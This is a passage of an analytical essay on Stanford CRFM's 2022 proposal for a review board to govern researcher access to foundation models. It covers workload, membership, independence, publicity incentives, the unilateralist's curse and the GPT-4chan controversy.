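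Ethics review at NeurIPS shows how easily reviewers can leave out their reasons. In 2022, they flagged more than 112 papers in the main track without explanation, and the ethics specialists sometimes struggled to work out what the problem was. A year later, the conference required reviewers to name at least one area of concern. NeurIPS (2026) lets researchers whose papers are accepted choose whether to publish their ethics reviews, but doesn't offer this choice for rejected papers. Other researchers would learn the most about where the limits are from the refusals.

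### The amount of work

Suppose the board receives 200 proposals in a year and gives each one to three reviewers. Of the 600 reviews, the developer's staff would write 200 and outside members would write 400. If there are 20 outside members, each would review 20 proposals. At two hours per review, including discussion, each would spend a full working week on reviews that year.

This is a lot more than ethics reviewers do elsewhere. In 2021, NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers for 265 flagged papers, and each reviewed four or five. The limit for 2026 is five. A two- or three-page proposal is much shorter than a conference paper, but reviewers of access requests would also have to answer researchers, negotiate and read revisions.

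The board would need 80 outside members to bring the load down to five reviews each. They might be hard to find. NeurIPS invited 328 people to review ethics in 2022 and 128 accepted, and at that rate the board would have to invite about 205. A board that large would also find it harder to treat similar proposals alike, because each member would see only a few cases a year, and the chairs would have more summaries to write and more disagreements to resolve.

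Alternatively, the board could filter proposals first, approving routine requests for API access quickly and saving its full procedure for weights and sensitive research. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that an initial check by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that reached the faculty panel, because many grants posed no substantial risk. In the example, the same reduction would leave 100 proposals and ten reviews for each of the 20 outside members. Filtering would save less time if most applicants wanted weights.

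The number of applications is the most uncertain part of this calculation. Microsoft's two rounds had 14 projects in total, while OpenAI's programme for academics attracted tens of thousands of applicants. If only 10,000 of them had written proposals, the 20 outside members would still have had to review 1,000 each. A board of this kind could handle requests for unusual access, but not control ordinary use of a popular API.

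### Why a model is different from a grant

A funder can pay a grant in instalments and stop if something goes wrong. The Ethics and Society Review was arranging for researchers to report each year on whether their projects had changed. Similarly, a developer that provides API access can close Duarte's account. But if she had a copy of the weights, the developer could not use an annual report to get them back. The review before the release therefore has to be much better than the review of a grant.

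The board would also have to judge whether strangers from all over the world were competent and honest. The Stanford panel's experience with ethics statements is little help with this, because the panel reviews professors at its own university, whom it can meet and the university can discipline. If the board relied on reputation, it would favour well-known universities and shut out many of the researchers whose perspectives Liang and colleagues wanted to include.

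An overcautious access board could also do more harm than an overcautious funding panel, because it could make some research impossible rather than just inconvenient. Bernstein and colleagues argue that their panel doesn't threaten academic freedom, since a researcher who disagrees with it can look for money elsewhere. But only Heron's developer can give Duarte access to Heron. If it rejects her proposal, she can study another model, but she may never learn whether Heron leaks private data.

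Finally, a funder usually has little to lose from the results of a study. Duarte's study could embarrass Heron's developer or expose it to lawsuits, and the developer would review her proposal and make the final decision. Neither the Stanford panel nor NeurIPS gives the subject of the research that role.

Microsoft's Turing Academic Program is closer to what the board would have done, because it gave outside researchers access to models they could not otherwise use. In the first phase, six universities worked on five projects with one of Microsoft's smaller models. Horvitz and Tiwary's *Tapping into Large Language Models with Microsoft's Turing Academic Program* describes a second phase with seven universities, nine projects and a language model of 530 billion parameters, three times the size of GPT-3. Microsoft also provided the computing power to run experiments, which the universities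 would have had to find themselves if they had received only the models' weights.

The programme produced useful research, some of it on the models' faults. A group at Brown University studied how biased wording in a prompt affects what a language model writes. Stanford's project was *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, CRFM's benchmark for comparing many models, so the centre that proposed the board also benefited from this kind of access. This suggests that a company can let academics examine an unreleased model and that they will publish what they find.

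The programme is less useful as evidence about review by outsiders, because Microsoft ran it and worked closely with the universities it accepted. Microsoft names four to seven of its employees on each first-phase project, and many of them worked on more than one. Academics got expert help with a complicated model, but it came from the company whose model they were testing. Microsoft could hardly have staffed 200 projects this way, and a researcher like Duarte might have preferred to work without the developer's staff on her team.

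## Who would sit on the board, and what would make it legitimate

The Stanford board would have brought the developer together with outsiders, whereas the universities in Microsoft's programme dealt only with Microsoft. Liang and colleagues set three requirements for choosing these outsiders. Members should understand both what foundation models can and can't do and how technology affects society. They should represent the wider community, which means academia, industry and civil society, as well as a broad range of institutions and demographic groups. Finally, the board should be legitimate, a word the paper doesn't define but uses for a board that the public trusts and has good reason to trust.

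Liang and colleagues openly discuss one conflict, over the developers' own seats. They think the public probably wouldn't trust a board dominated by developers, and would be right not to. If developers had no seats, the board might get less done and lose touch with reality. Liang and colleagues propose a "pragmatic balance" but give no numbers.

### Knowledge, representation and trust

In the spring of 2022, the people who knew PaLM and Gopher best worked for Google and DeepMind, because hardly anyone else had used the models. Outside academics who knew a closed model well had usually depended on its developer for access. A board that chose members for their knowledge of these models would therefore have included many people who worked for the developers or needed their goodwill.

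Choosing members for their independence could leave the board short of expertise. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses the energy company Enron as an example of outside scrutiny that failed. Enron's auditors missed a long-running fraud partly because they were too close to its managers, but the committee that oversaw the auditors also lacked expertise and resources. A review board could fail in either way, and recruiting experts from AI companies to fill gaps in its knowledge would make it more likely to be too close to the companies it reviews.

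Giving a group seats on the board would not ensure that it has a say on every proposal, because only about three members would review each one. In the earlier example, a board with 20 outside members receives 200 proposals a year, and each proposal goes to two outsiders and one member of the developer's staff. If four of the 20 came from civil society and the chairs picked reviewers at random, 63% of proposals would have no reviewer from civil society ($\frac{16}{20} \times \frac{15}{19}$). The chairs could assign one of the four to every proposal, but each of the four would then write 50 reviews a year, while the other outsiders would each write 12 or 13.

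Those four might also know much less about machine learning than the other reviewers. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) deals with this problem sensibly in a narrower field. It recommends permanent review forums for models trained on brain data, with seats for neuroscientists, clinicians, industry, policymakers, and disability and neurodivergent communities. Researchers would write briefs and explainers for the forums, so members would not need to be experts when they joined. It is easier to say whom a brain model affects than whom GPT-3 affects, but the Stanford board could have used similar explainers.

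In a 2021 report, the Stanford group (Bommasani and colleagues) suggested that a neutral third party, which they called a "staged release board", might choose who gets early access to a model, since a developer that chooses for itself invites accusations of favouritism. Under the 2022 plan, the developer would review every proposal and make the final decision. That probably made the plan easier for a company to accept, but the company could still be accused of favouritism.

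### What the proposal leaves open

Liang and colleagues presented the board as a sketch that would need experiments and more discussion, so it's reasonable that they left out some rules. But several of the missing rules would determine whether the board was independent.

| Question left open | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Whoever does can fill the board with people who favour one release policy |
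| Who chooses the chairs? | The chairs pick the reviewers for each proposal and write the recommendation |
| How long do members serve, and who can remove them? | A member whom a developer can remove has a reason to please it |
| Does the board pay them? | Without pay, the work suits people whose university or company already pays them |
| Who funds the board? | Developers have the most money to offer and could stop offering it |
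| What counts as a conflict of interest? | A reviewer might hold a grant from the developer, own its shares or work for its rival |
| Who hears an appeal? | A rejected researcher can complain only to the people who rejected the proposal |

Liang and colleagues don't discuss pay for board members, which is odd because they write that members, like everyone else involved, must have strong incentives to take part. They then describe what developers, researchers and the general public would gain, but don't mention the members again.

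Rivals on the same board would also be a problem. Someone from Google who reviewed a request for an unreleased OpenAI model could learn things about it that OpenAI would rather keep secret. The simplest rule would be for each developer to review only requests for its own models, but the developer would still have a stake in the result, as Heron's did. The American federal rules for institutional review boards are stricter. A committee must have at least one member from outside the institution, and a member with a conflicting interest in a project may supply information but can't take part in reviewing it. Under a rule like that, the developer could have told the Stanford board about its model and its security concerns, and the other reviewers would have written the recommendation.

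Anderljung and colleagues argue that for scrutiny to be independent, a developer has to give up some control over who scrutinises its models and what they are paid, what they study and how, what access they get, and what happens to their results. They had auditors and outside researchers in mind, but the same test can be applied to people who review research proposals. In the Stanford scheme, the developer sets the agenda through its call for proposals and makes the final decision on access. The board therefore had its best chance of independence in how its reviewers were chosen and paid, but the scheme has no rules for either.

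### Democracy as a way of deciding

Liang and colleagues want "democratising AI" to mean governing it collectively, through fair procedures that aim at better outcomes, rather than letting everyone use it, which is what people often mean by the phrase. They say they are asking how the community should decide about release, not which release policy is good.

Either kind of democratisation can happen without the other. When Meta let anyone download its smaller OPT models, it democratised access to them, but nobody outside Meta had a say in the decision. If a fair process had concluded that Meta should keep the models to itself, the decision would have been democratic, though fewer people could have used the models.

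Liang and colleagues favoured procedure because of the same uncertainty that made them cautious about future releases. They thought the models of 2027 might be unrecognisable to people in 2022, and that a developer's abilities and commitments might also change. They concluded that the field couldn't rely only on predicting what a release would do, and needed a process that could handle unexpected developments.

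This is a good argument for a process that people can revise, but it doesn't show that any particular process is fair. Fairness also matters more when nobody can tell in advance whether a decision will turn out well, because people who dislike the decision need some other reason to accept it. They might accept it because they had a say, because the people deciding had nothing to gain, or because they can replace those people next time. A board with no rules on appointment, conflicts of interest or terms can't yet offer any of these reasons.

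Appointing experts can be compatible with democracy. Voters in most countries don't elect judges or central bankers, but elected politicians usually help appoint them, under laws that a later parliament can change, and somebody can remove a judge who takes bribes. The Stanford board would have had no elected body above it. Liang and colleagues rely on transparency to make it accountable. Publishing a bad decision lets people criticise the members who made it, but not replace them. In practice, the members would have answered to whoever appointed them, and might also have wanted to protect their reputations.

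It is also unclear who belongs to the community that is supposed to decide. Liang and colleagues say the general public would benefit from wider access, more collaboration and more transparency, but they give it no part in choosing the board. In the invented case of Ana Duarte and Heron, one of the three reviewers was a privacy lawyer. The people whose phone numbers were in Heron's training data had an interest in a study of what it had memorised. The lawyer might have defended them well, but they hadn't chosen her and wouldn't have known she was speaking for them.

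The board more closely resembles a profession governing itself. Reich, the political philosopher among the four authors, presented the matter in those terms that spring. Basu (2022), in *Accountable AI, Foundation Models, and Embodied AI*, quotes Reich's speech at a Stanford conference, where he told AI scientists they lacked "a dense institutional footprint of professional norms and ethics". He contrasted them with biomedical researchers, who have the Hippocratic oath, professional licences and institutional review boards. He thought that regulators could not keep up with the technology and that the scientists would have to organise themselves.

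Reich's model was gene editing, according to The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the CRISPR technique, had organised scientists around a voluntary rule against experimenting on human embryos. Journals agreed not to publish work that broke the rule, and scientific bodies promised to bar offenders from their conferences. The scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited babies anyway, and lost his job and went to prison.

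The comparison is helpful, but it supports a weaker claim than that the board would be democratic. Scientists can agree on a rule because they know the work and can act before a legislature does. That gives other scientists a reason to follow the rule and may give lawmakers time to act, which is roughly Reich's argument. But an agreement among scientists doesn't give the public a share in the decision. He Jiankui's punishment also shows how much a profession relies on the state, since his colleagues could exclude him but only a court could imprison him. The board would have been much easier to defend if Liang and colleagues had called it a form of professional self-government.

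### The 2021 dispute over CRFM

Somebody would have had to bring the first board together, but in early 2023 there was still no standards body or usual convener for discussions about releasing models. CRFM was an obvious candidate because it had proposed the idea. But some prominent ethics researchers had distrusted the centre since its launch in August 2021.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team together. Google fired Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the costs and biases of large language models. It later fired Mitchell too. Eight months after Gebru's dismissal, Stanford opened a large centre to study much the same models, which it called foundation models, and invited Gebru, Mitchell and Bender to its first workshop.

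Gebru and Bender declined invitations to the workshop. Mitchell, who had moved to Hugging Face, gave a talk that Stanford CRFM's programme lists as "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". She told the audience that her "gut reaction was to decline" as well. She scrolled through the list of people at HAI, CRFM's parent institute, and pointed out how similar its founding faculty had been to one another. She didn't think anyone had meant to exclude people, but she said that an institution that isn't deliberate about its biases ends up telling some people they are less welcome than others. She also questioned what Stanford would give up, ethically and intellectually, by working with technology companies in return for computing power. Still, she found the workshop and the centre's report more inclusive than HAI had been, and said she had come because she respected many of the researchers there.

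The name caused the most argument. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called it an attempt at "erasure" in Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*. She said that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the history of criticism of large language models, including Gebru's firing. Others thought the name was too flattering. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, argued that a foundation has to be reliable, and that GPT-3 was closer to a parlour trick. In one of their tests, they gave it a story about somebody who mixes a little grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They quoted Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it made the models seem inevitable.

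Bommasani and Liang, in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, replied that "large language model" was too narrow because developers were training similar models on images, proteins and other data. The centre had spent weeks choosing a name and had held a tournament between candidates, including "base model" and "pluripotent model". They chose "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished until somebody builds on it, and because a bad one endangers the whole building. They called the existing models shaky foundations. They distinguished "foundation" from "foundational" because they didn't claim that these models were the basis of all AI.

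They conceded part of Whittaker's point, writing that the new term could weaken or even erase the history of criticism and that people who used it should make that history clear. This depends on other writers making the effort. Liang and his colleagues did so in the 2022 proposal, where they cite the Stochastic Parrots paper on the harm careless deployment can do. But readers who don't already know the story won't learn anything about Google from a citation.

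The objections to CRFM's agenda matter more for the board than the name does. When the workshop asked how universities, governments and companies could work together on these models, Bender asked on Twitter whether "don't" was a possible answer, and whether industry would listen. Bommasani and Liang insisted that the current path was not inevitable and that developers would have to change how they collect data and share power. But the board would have started work only after a developer had trained a model and decided to invite research. It could have recommended against giving Duarte the weights, but it would have had no chance to object before the developer trained Heron on private data.

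Other critics doubted that central institutions could speak for the people these models affect. In a commentary on foundation models in schools, which Stanford CRFM published on its own website, they argued that only rich institutions could afford to train the models, so teachers and students would have no part in the early choices about data and design. Communities usually debate in public what their schools should teach, but a developer could decide some of it without them. Gebru holds a similar view of AI in general, and Stanford HAI quotes her as saying that "we have to work context by context, community by community."

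A single board would have serious trouble representing the communities a model affects. If 20 people review requests for a model that schools, hospitals and courts on several continents might use, most of those communities will have no member on the board, however carefully its members are chosen. Asking local specialists to review particular proposals would help with a study of, say, exam marking in Kenya, but it would help less with a study of the model in general, because such a study affects all of these communities a little.

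Bender also worried that exaggerated claims for foundation models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Bommasani and Liang answered that attention to these models needn't displace anything, and that many people at CRFM worked on other subjects or were sceptics themselves. But the point about CRFM's staff doesn't address Bender's concern about money and attention across the whole field, which a centre of that size is bound to influence somewhat. The Bulwark reported in 2022 that people still suspected Stanford of seeking "intellectual hegemony" over AI, though it attributed some of the suspicion to professional envy.

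### Few comments on the board itself

Mitchell's, Whittaker's and Bender's objections date from the months around the centre's launch, well before anyone proposed the board. They are evidence that some ethics researchers would have been wary of a board convened by CRFM, but they don't address its membership or procedure. Ethics researchers seem to have published very little on either. Anderljung and colleagues quote the proposal only on the need for people from many cultures and disciplines to examine the models.

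Liang and colleagues thank 23 people for feedback, including Jeff Dean of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Susan Zhang, who led the work on OPT at Meta, and several colleagues from Stanford. The list also includes Iason Gabriel and Laura Weidinger, who studied the ethics of AI at DeepMind, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had told Tech Brew the year before that industry control of research had led to doctors endorsing cigarettes. Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and Whittaker are not on the list. Liang and colleagues may have asked them and received no answer, but a board recruited from the same circle would have had good links to developers and weak ones to their best-known critics.

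Marcus and Davis would have been a good test of such a board. They say OpenAI had refused them proper scientific access to GPT-3 for more than a year. They had already called the model a parlour trick, so they were unlikely to be a company's first choice of applicant. If the board had recommended giving them access, critics would have seen that it was worth applying.

Organisations other than CRFM could have convened the board. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests two that could develop standards for sharing models. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from companies, universities and civil society, had already published guidelines for publishing research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had more technical expertise, but its members had generally not released their most advanced models openly. A standard written there would probably favour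 caution, or at least look as if it protected the members' secrets. A university centre has no model to sell, which gives it an advantage over an industry body as long as it doesn't depend on the companies in other ways.

### How independent was CRFM?

In June 2022, four weeks after the proposal appeared, Potts, a Stanford colleague and friendly interviewer, asked Liang whether he worried that ties to large technology companies affected what the centre was willing to say. Potts said that his own students often took jobs at these companies and that he and his colleagues often received funding from them. He liked to think of himself as independent, but he worried that these ties affected what he was willing to say.

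Liang said that CRFM's independence was definitely on his mind. He considered the center independent because it was part of a university and had no product to sell, though he and his colleagues had many friends in industry. If they found a fault in a model, they could make "a huge ruckus", but they would probably tell the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem. If it didn't, they would have the right to challenge it publicly. He compared this with computer security, where a researcher who finds a hole in a program warns the developer before telling the world.

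Potts then described a harder case. A company invites CRFM to examine a model it has invested heavily in, and CRFM finds that the model is unsafe and can't be repaired. The company is given a few months to withdraw it and does nothing. Potts called this the test of the centre's true independence. Liang agreed that it would be interesting when it came up, and added that companies know far more than CRFM about the harm their models do in practice, so he wanted them to be more transparent.

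Liang was probably right about the companies' knowledge, but that makes independence harder. A centre that needs a company's information has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody makes a threat. The comparison with computer security is only partly reassuring for the same reason. Someone who finds a hole in a program they have installed can publish the details without the company's help, but a researcher who studies a model on the company's servers can lose access after publishing one critical paper. Liang described how he would want the centre to behave, but he didn't mention any rule about funding or a deadline for going public.

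The interview was about CRFM, but the professors on the board would have had the same ties. A strict rule excluding anyone with a developer's money or a former student on its staff would leave very few people who knew the largest models well. It would be more practical to publish each member's ties and keep members away from proposals that involve a company they depend on. With two outsiders on each proposal, the chairs could usually find a pair without ties to the developer, as long as the board wasn't drawn from a few laboratories with the same sponsors.

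Liang told Potts that work on such a scale should be governed in a much more decentralised way, and he hoped that other universities would set up centres like CRFM. Several centres could have nominated members, so that no single one controlled the board. CRFM named a five-member advisory board in December 2023, but its task was to advise on the centre's own index of how transparent developers are (Stanford HAI, *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

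## What a board without binding power could do

The board would only have given advice and, however independent its members were, could not have made a developer release or withhold a model. A developer might still have followed the advice because the reviewers had told it something new, because outsiders would find out if it didn't, or because it wanted to keep the benefits of taking part.

### Telling a developer something new

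Reviewers can change a decision simply by noticing something, as one of Duarte's did by pointing out that she could use Heron's API to test what it had memorised. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider such discussions more generally, when several parties can each take an action that affects everyone. They suggest that the parties start by sharing their data and reasoning. But this takes time, the information may be dangerous to share, and well-informed people may still disagree.

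A developer could learn something even from reviewers who gave no reasons. If five developers consider similar releases and four decide against them, the fifth has probably overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be in a simple case where the true value of the action and each party's error in estimating it both come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A party deciding alone should act whenever its estimate is above 0. If two parties can act, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. A developer rarely knows how many of its rivals have turned down a similar request, but a board that asked for linked applications might know.

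New information from the board helps only if the developer is unsure about a study. It doesn't help when the developer already understands the study and rejects it because the results would be embarrassing.

### What each side would gain

Liang and colleagues said developers would get feedback from a trusted body, an organised way to ask outside researchers for help, and relief from setting release standards alone. Researchers would get a single place to apply for access, advice on studying the models responsibly, and a better idea of the problems developers face.

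Researchers had the strongest incentive, because many of them could not get access any other way. Developers had less to gain. Microsoft had found outside help without a board, and any company could ask a few professors for feedback. Sharing responsibility is harder for a developer to arrange without a board. If Duarte misused her access, Heron's developer could say that independent reviewers had recommended her. But the developer would have made the final decision, so the public could reasonably still blame it. A board that did provide a good excuse might also make developers less careful.

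A board could benefit the public, for example through wider access and more transparency, which is a good reason to want one. But these benefits would give a developer a reason to join only if customers, journalists or politicians rewarded it for taking part.

### The price of ignoring advice

Liang and colleagues wanted the wider community to know when a developer departed from the board's recommendation. A simple model shows when this might work. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let $G$ be what the developer gains by overriding the advice, $q$ the chance that outsiders learn of it, and $C$ the cost to its reputation if they do. The developer overrides the board when

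$$G > qC.$$

Suppose the board recommends giving Duarte access to Heron, but the developer would rather refuse. Refusing would save it \$1 million in likely legal costs, but would do \$3 million of damage to its reputation if outsiders found out. If the board keeps its recommendations private, the chance of that might be 20%. The expected damage is then \$0.6 million, so the developer refuses. If the board publishes each recommendation next to the developer's decision, the chance might rise to 60% and the expected damage to \$1.8 million, so the developer gives Duarte access. Refusing loses the developer money on average whenever the chance of exposure is above one third.

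But if refusing saves the developer \$5 million, it will refuse no matter what the board publishes, because even certain exposure would cost only \$3 million. Publicity can settle disputes in which the developer has little at stake, but those are probably not the ones that matter most to everyone else.

The damage to a company's reputation also depends on who notices its decision. A company that hopes to hire Duarte's students will care what her department thinks of it. Overriding a board known for bad advice would do very little damage, and turning away one academic would cause less outrage than ignoring a warning that later proved right.

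The chairs could also save a developer from embarrassment by recommending whatever the developer wanted. The record would then show no overrides, and a board with no influence would look the same as one whose advice every developer respected. Publishing the individual reviews, or at least how many reviewers supported each proposal, would help people tell the two apart.

Too much publicity can drive developers out of a board that, unlike a court, they are free to leave. Suppose membership is worth \$2 million a year to Heron's developer, which expects to override the board once a year in a dispute like the \$5 million one. With a 60% chance of exposure, the dispute costs the developer \$1.8 million on average, so staying is just worthwhile. With a 90% chance, the average cost is \$2.7 million, and the developer does better to leave unless leaving would itself cost more than \$0.7 million.

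### How much to publish

Liang and colleagues left most questions about publication to the board, but they promised that people would know when a developer overrode its recommendation. The board would therefore have to publish at least its recommendation and the developer's decision. It could still keep the full proposal and the reviews confidential.

Recording a refusal without the reason can be unfair to the developer. Suppose Heron's developer rejects Duarte's proposal because it has just found a security hole in its API that will take a month to repair. Announcing the reason would help attackers, but without it the refusal would look the same as an attempt to hide embarrassing results, and a sensible decision would hurt the developer's reputation. The board could tell the public that it had seen the reason and found it convincing, then publish the details after the repair.

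Somebody also has to decide which reasons for secrecy are compelling. If the developer decides, it controls its own risk of exposure and will be most tempted to claim confidentiality for its most embarrassing overrides. The outside members would be a better choice if they could see the evidence, but the proposal gives them no right to demand it, so a developer could still tell them very little.

### Developers who stay outside

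Publicity and benefits affect only the developers that care about them. Even a few developers that don't care can matter a great deal, because of what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several well-meaning parties can take a harmful action, the decision rests with whichever is most optimistic about it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

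If each of $N$ parties has a probability $p$ of wrongly judging the action to be good, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose that five developers each have a similar model, that releasing the weights would be a mistake, and that each developer has a 10% chance of releasing them anyway.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one developer releases |
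|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | $1-0.9^5$ = 41% |
| Three always obey a board that advises against release, and two stay outside | $1-0.9^2$ = 19% |
| Four always obey the board, and one stays outside | 10% |
| All five hold a vote and obey the majority | 0.9% |

A board with three obedient members cuts the risk by more than half, to 19%, but that is still high if the release can't be undone. The table is also based on the assumptions that one release does all the damage, that the developers are equally likely to make the mistake, and that the board always gives the right advice. Obedience is another assumption, since the Stanford proposal would have let members ignore the board. If each of the three members ignored the board's advice one in five times that the member wanted to release, the combined risk would rise from 19% to 24%.

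The developers that stay outside the board are likely to be the less cautious ones. Suppose that three careful developers each have a 2% chance of releasing and two bolder ones each have a 20% chance. With no board, the chance of at least one release is about 40%. If the three careful developers join and always obey, the board covers most of the field, but the chance falls only to 36%.

The other doubtful assumption is that developers decide independently. They read the same research and watch one another. If all five would always make the same decision without a board, the risk would be 10%, and having three of them obey a board wouldn't lower it, because the other two would still make the same mistake.

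Voluntary restraint can work. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety together. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. But the microbiologists had agreed to wait for a discussion that took place within a year, while the board would have needed companies to accept unwelcome advice for as long as they were members.

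Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a country should take part in a vote when it intends to ignore the result. Such a country would influence what the others do without giving up any of its own freedom. Every developer on the Stanford board would have been in that position. This seems to me a good reason to give more say to developers that promise in advance to follow the board's advice, at least on the release of model weights.

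### When release is not the mistake

All these calculations assume that the release would do more harm than good. If it would do more good than harm, having five independent developers helps, because one will probably go ahead even if several are too cautious. A board that persuaded all five to hold back would then make things worse.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their view. Many advances came from people who ignored what most of their contemporaries thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that people in the past may have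 been so deferential that the curse did some good by counteracting it. Nobody on either side has counted the cases, so I wouldn't put much weight on history here.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also arises when any one party can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Suppose Duarte needs access to five developers' models to compare what they have memorised, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly turning her down. The chance that at least one refuses is again 41%. If only one refused, a board would know that the other four had agreed and could ask that developer to explain its decision.

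### GPT-4chan

A case involving one person rather than a large developer tested some of these ideas. On 3 June 2022, 17 days after Stanford published the proposal, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning engineer with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had released openly, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism and conspiracy theories.

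He then used the model to post on the same board. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that ten bots made about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, a tenth of all the posts on /pol/. Some users suspected a government agent or a team of people. Empty messages revealed that the posters were bots. The model had learned from people who posted pictures without text, but it had no pictures to post.

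Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He had contacted the company a few weeks earlier, but it could not yet restrict who downloaded a model. The company left GPT-4chan up at first, with the site's demo tool switched off and a warning about the model's faults. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bots "pretty bad and inappropriate". He thought the model itself might help researchers study the darker parts of the web, and was interested that it had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

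Delangue was replying to KCramer in *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's page. KCramer had asked why Kilcher let the bots post unfiltered, and had tried a demo of the model with four harmless tweets. Three of the replies were "off the rails". One was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, asked in the thread for the kind of access control that medical researchers use. Applicants for certain medical datasets describe their research and sign an agreement, and for one collection they must first pass a course in research ethics. Kilcher asked her for a concrete harm that someone couldn't also cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J. Hugging Face hurriedly built a gate for the model, then blocked downloads altogether. The company explained in another thread on the same page, *Conditions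 for availability*, that it could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022), and several had posted copies elsewhere. Anyone could still get the weights from the Internet Archive.

### What the board could have done about it

The Stanford proposal excluded putting a model in front of users, so it did not cover Kilcher's bots. A board could not have stopped the training either, because Kilcher didn't need anyone's permission to use GPT-J or the posts. Far more than five people could have done what he did. If 1,000 people had the skills and each had a one in 1,000 chance of trying it, there was a 63% chance that at least one would.

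The board would also have considered questions such as whether to give researchers access to GPT-4chan's weights. If a researcher wanted to build a better hate speech detector, a reviewer could ask whether the project needed the weights or whether Kilcher could generate 100,000 sample posts and send those instead. In The Gradient, Andrey Kurenkov lists four earlier projects in which researchers trained models to generate hate speech but did not release them. One of the four, ToxiGen, offered its data to people who filled in a form about how they planned to use it.

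Reviewers might also have noticed that GPT-4chan's TruthfulQA result meant much less than it seemed to. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-3, GPT-J and GPT-4chan all did worse than random guessing. As Kurenkov points out, GPT-4chan's score could have improved if it had reproduced fewer common misconceptions and answered more randomly. It also did better on questions that called for a written answer, but the test counts a true answer as truthful even if it is irrelevant. Delangue had mentioned the result as one of the reasons for leaving the model up. A reviewer who knew the test well could have explained these problems before anyone downloaded the weights.

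The best time for a board to advise Kilcher was the few weeks between his first message to Hugging Face and his video. Hugging Face staff later said they should have asked him to delay the release. Kilcher wrote that he was "totally ok" with warnings, registration or other conditions, although he argued against a ban on all experiments involving people. He also objected to defining misuse by other websites' rules, which is roughly how Hugging Face defines it in the notice now on the model's page, *Access to this model has been disabled*. A researcher and a board could have negotiated these details. Kilcher said all this after the public outcry, so he might have been less flexible beforehand, but an adviser with no power over him could have been useful.

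The board's task would also have been more manageable than Hugging Face's, because no gate can ensure that everyone who downloads a model will use it only for research. The board would have considered what kind of access, if any, a particular researcher should have for a particular plan. It might have recommended giving most applicants only sample posts and sharing the weights with very few.

The proposal doesn't say what should happen when one party trains a model and another distributes it. As the developer, Kilcher would have made the final decision, but Hugging Face blocked the downloads regardless of what he wanted. Oakden-Rayner called the company a "model custodian" and wanted it to run an ethics review of the models on its site. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, supported the idea. A hosting site controls only its own copy of a model, but it can refuse a model from someone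 who has never heard of the board, so it has more practical power over a person like Kilcher than an advisory board would have had.

### The letter and its critics

On 21 June, Liang and Reich circulated an open letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reports that it had 360 signatures by 5 July, from people at universities and at companies including OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The letter said that Kilcher's use of the bot did "not meet any test of reasonableness" and that his actions deserved censure.

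The letter relied on the disapproval of other researchers, as the board would have. Kilcher was a poor target for this. Before the letter, Kurenkov had written that the controversy clearly benefited Kilcher as a YouTuber. The video already had 143,000 views and was his fifth most popular, although he earned no extra income from it. Kilcher tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were just mad that he had "Rick rolled" them, and *Automated Trolling*, an essay on the case, describes him as clearly enjoying the reaction. In the override model, someone like this can gain reputation by ignoring advice, so more exposure makes him more likely to ignore it. A company that hires from the signatories' departments has more to lose from their disapproval.

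Some researchers who disapproved of what Kilcher had done also disliked the letter. Dustin Tran of Google Brain opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan, but he said that a letter condemning "a single independent researcher" seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him as asking for something more civil and actionable. Others defended the model itself, arguing that people could use it to combat hate speech. Kilcher maintained that nobody had documented any harm.

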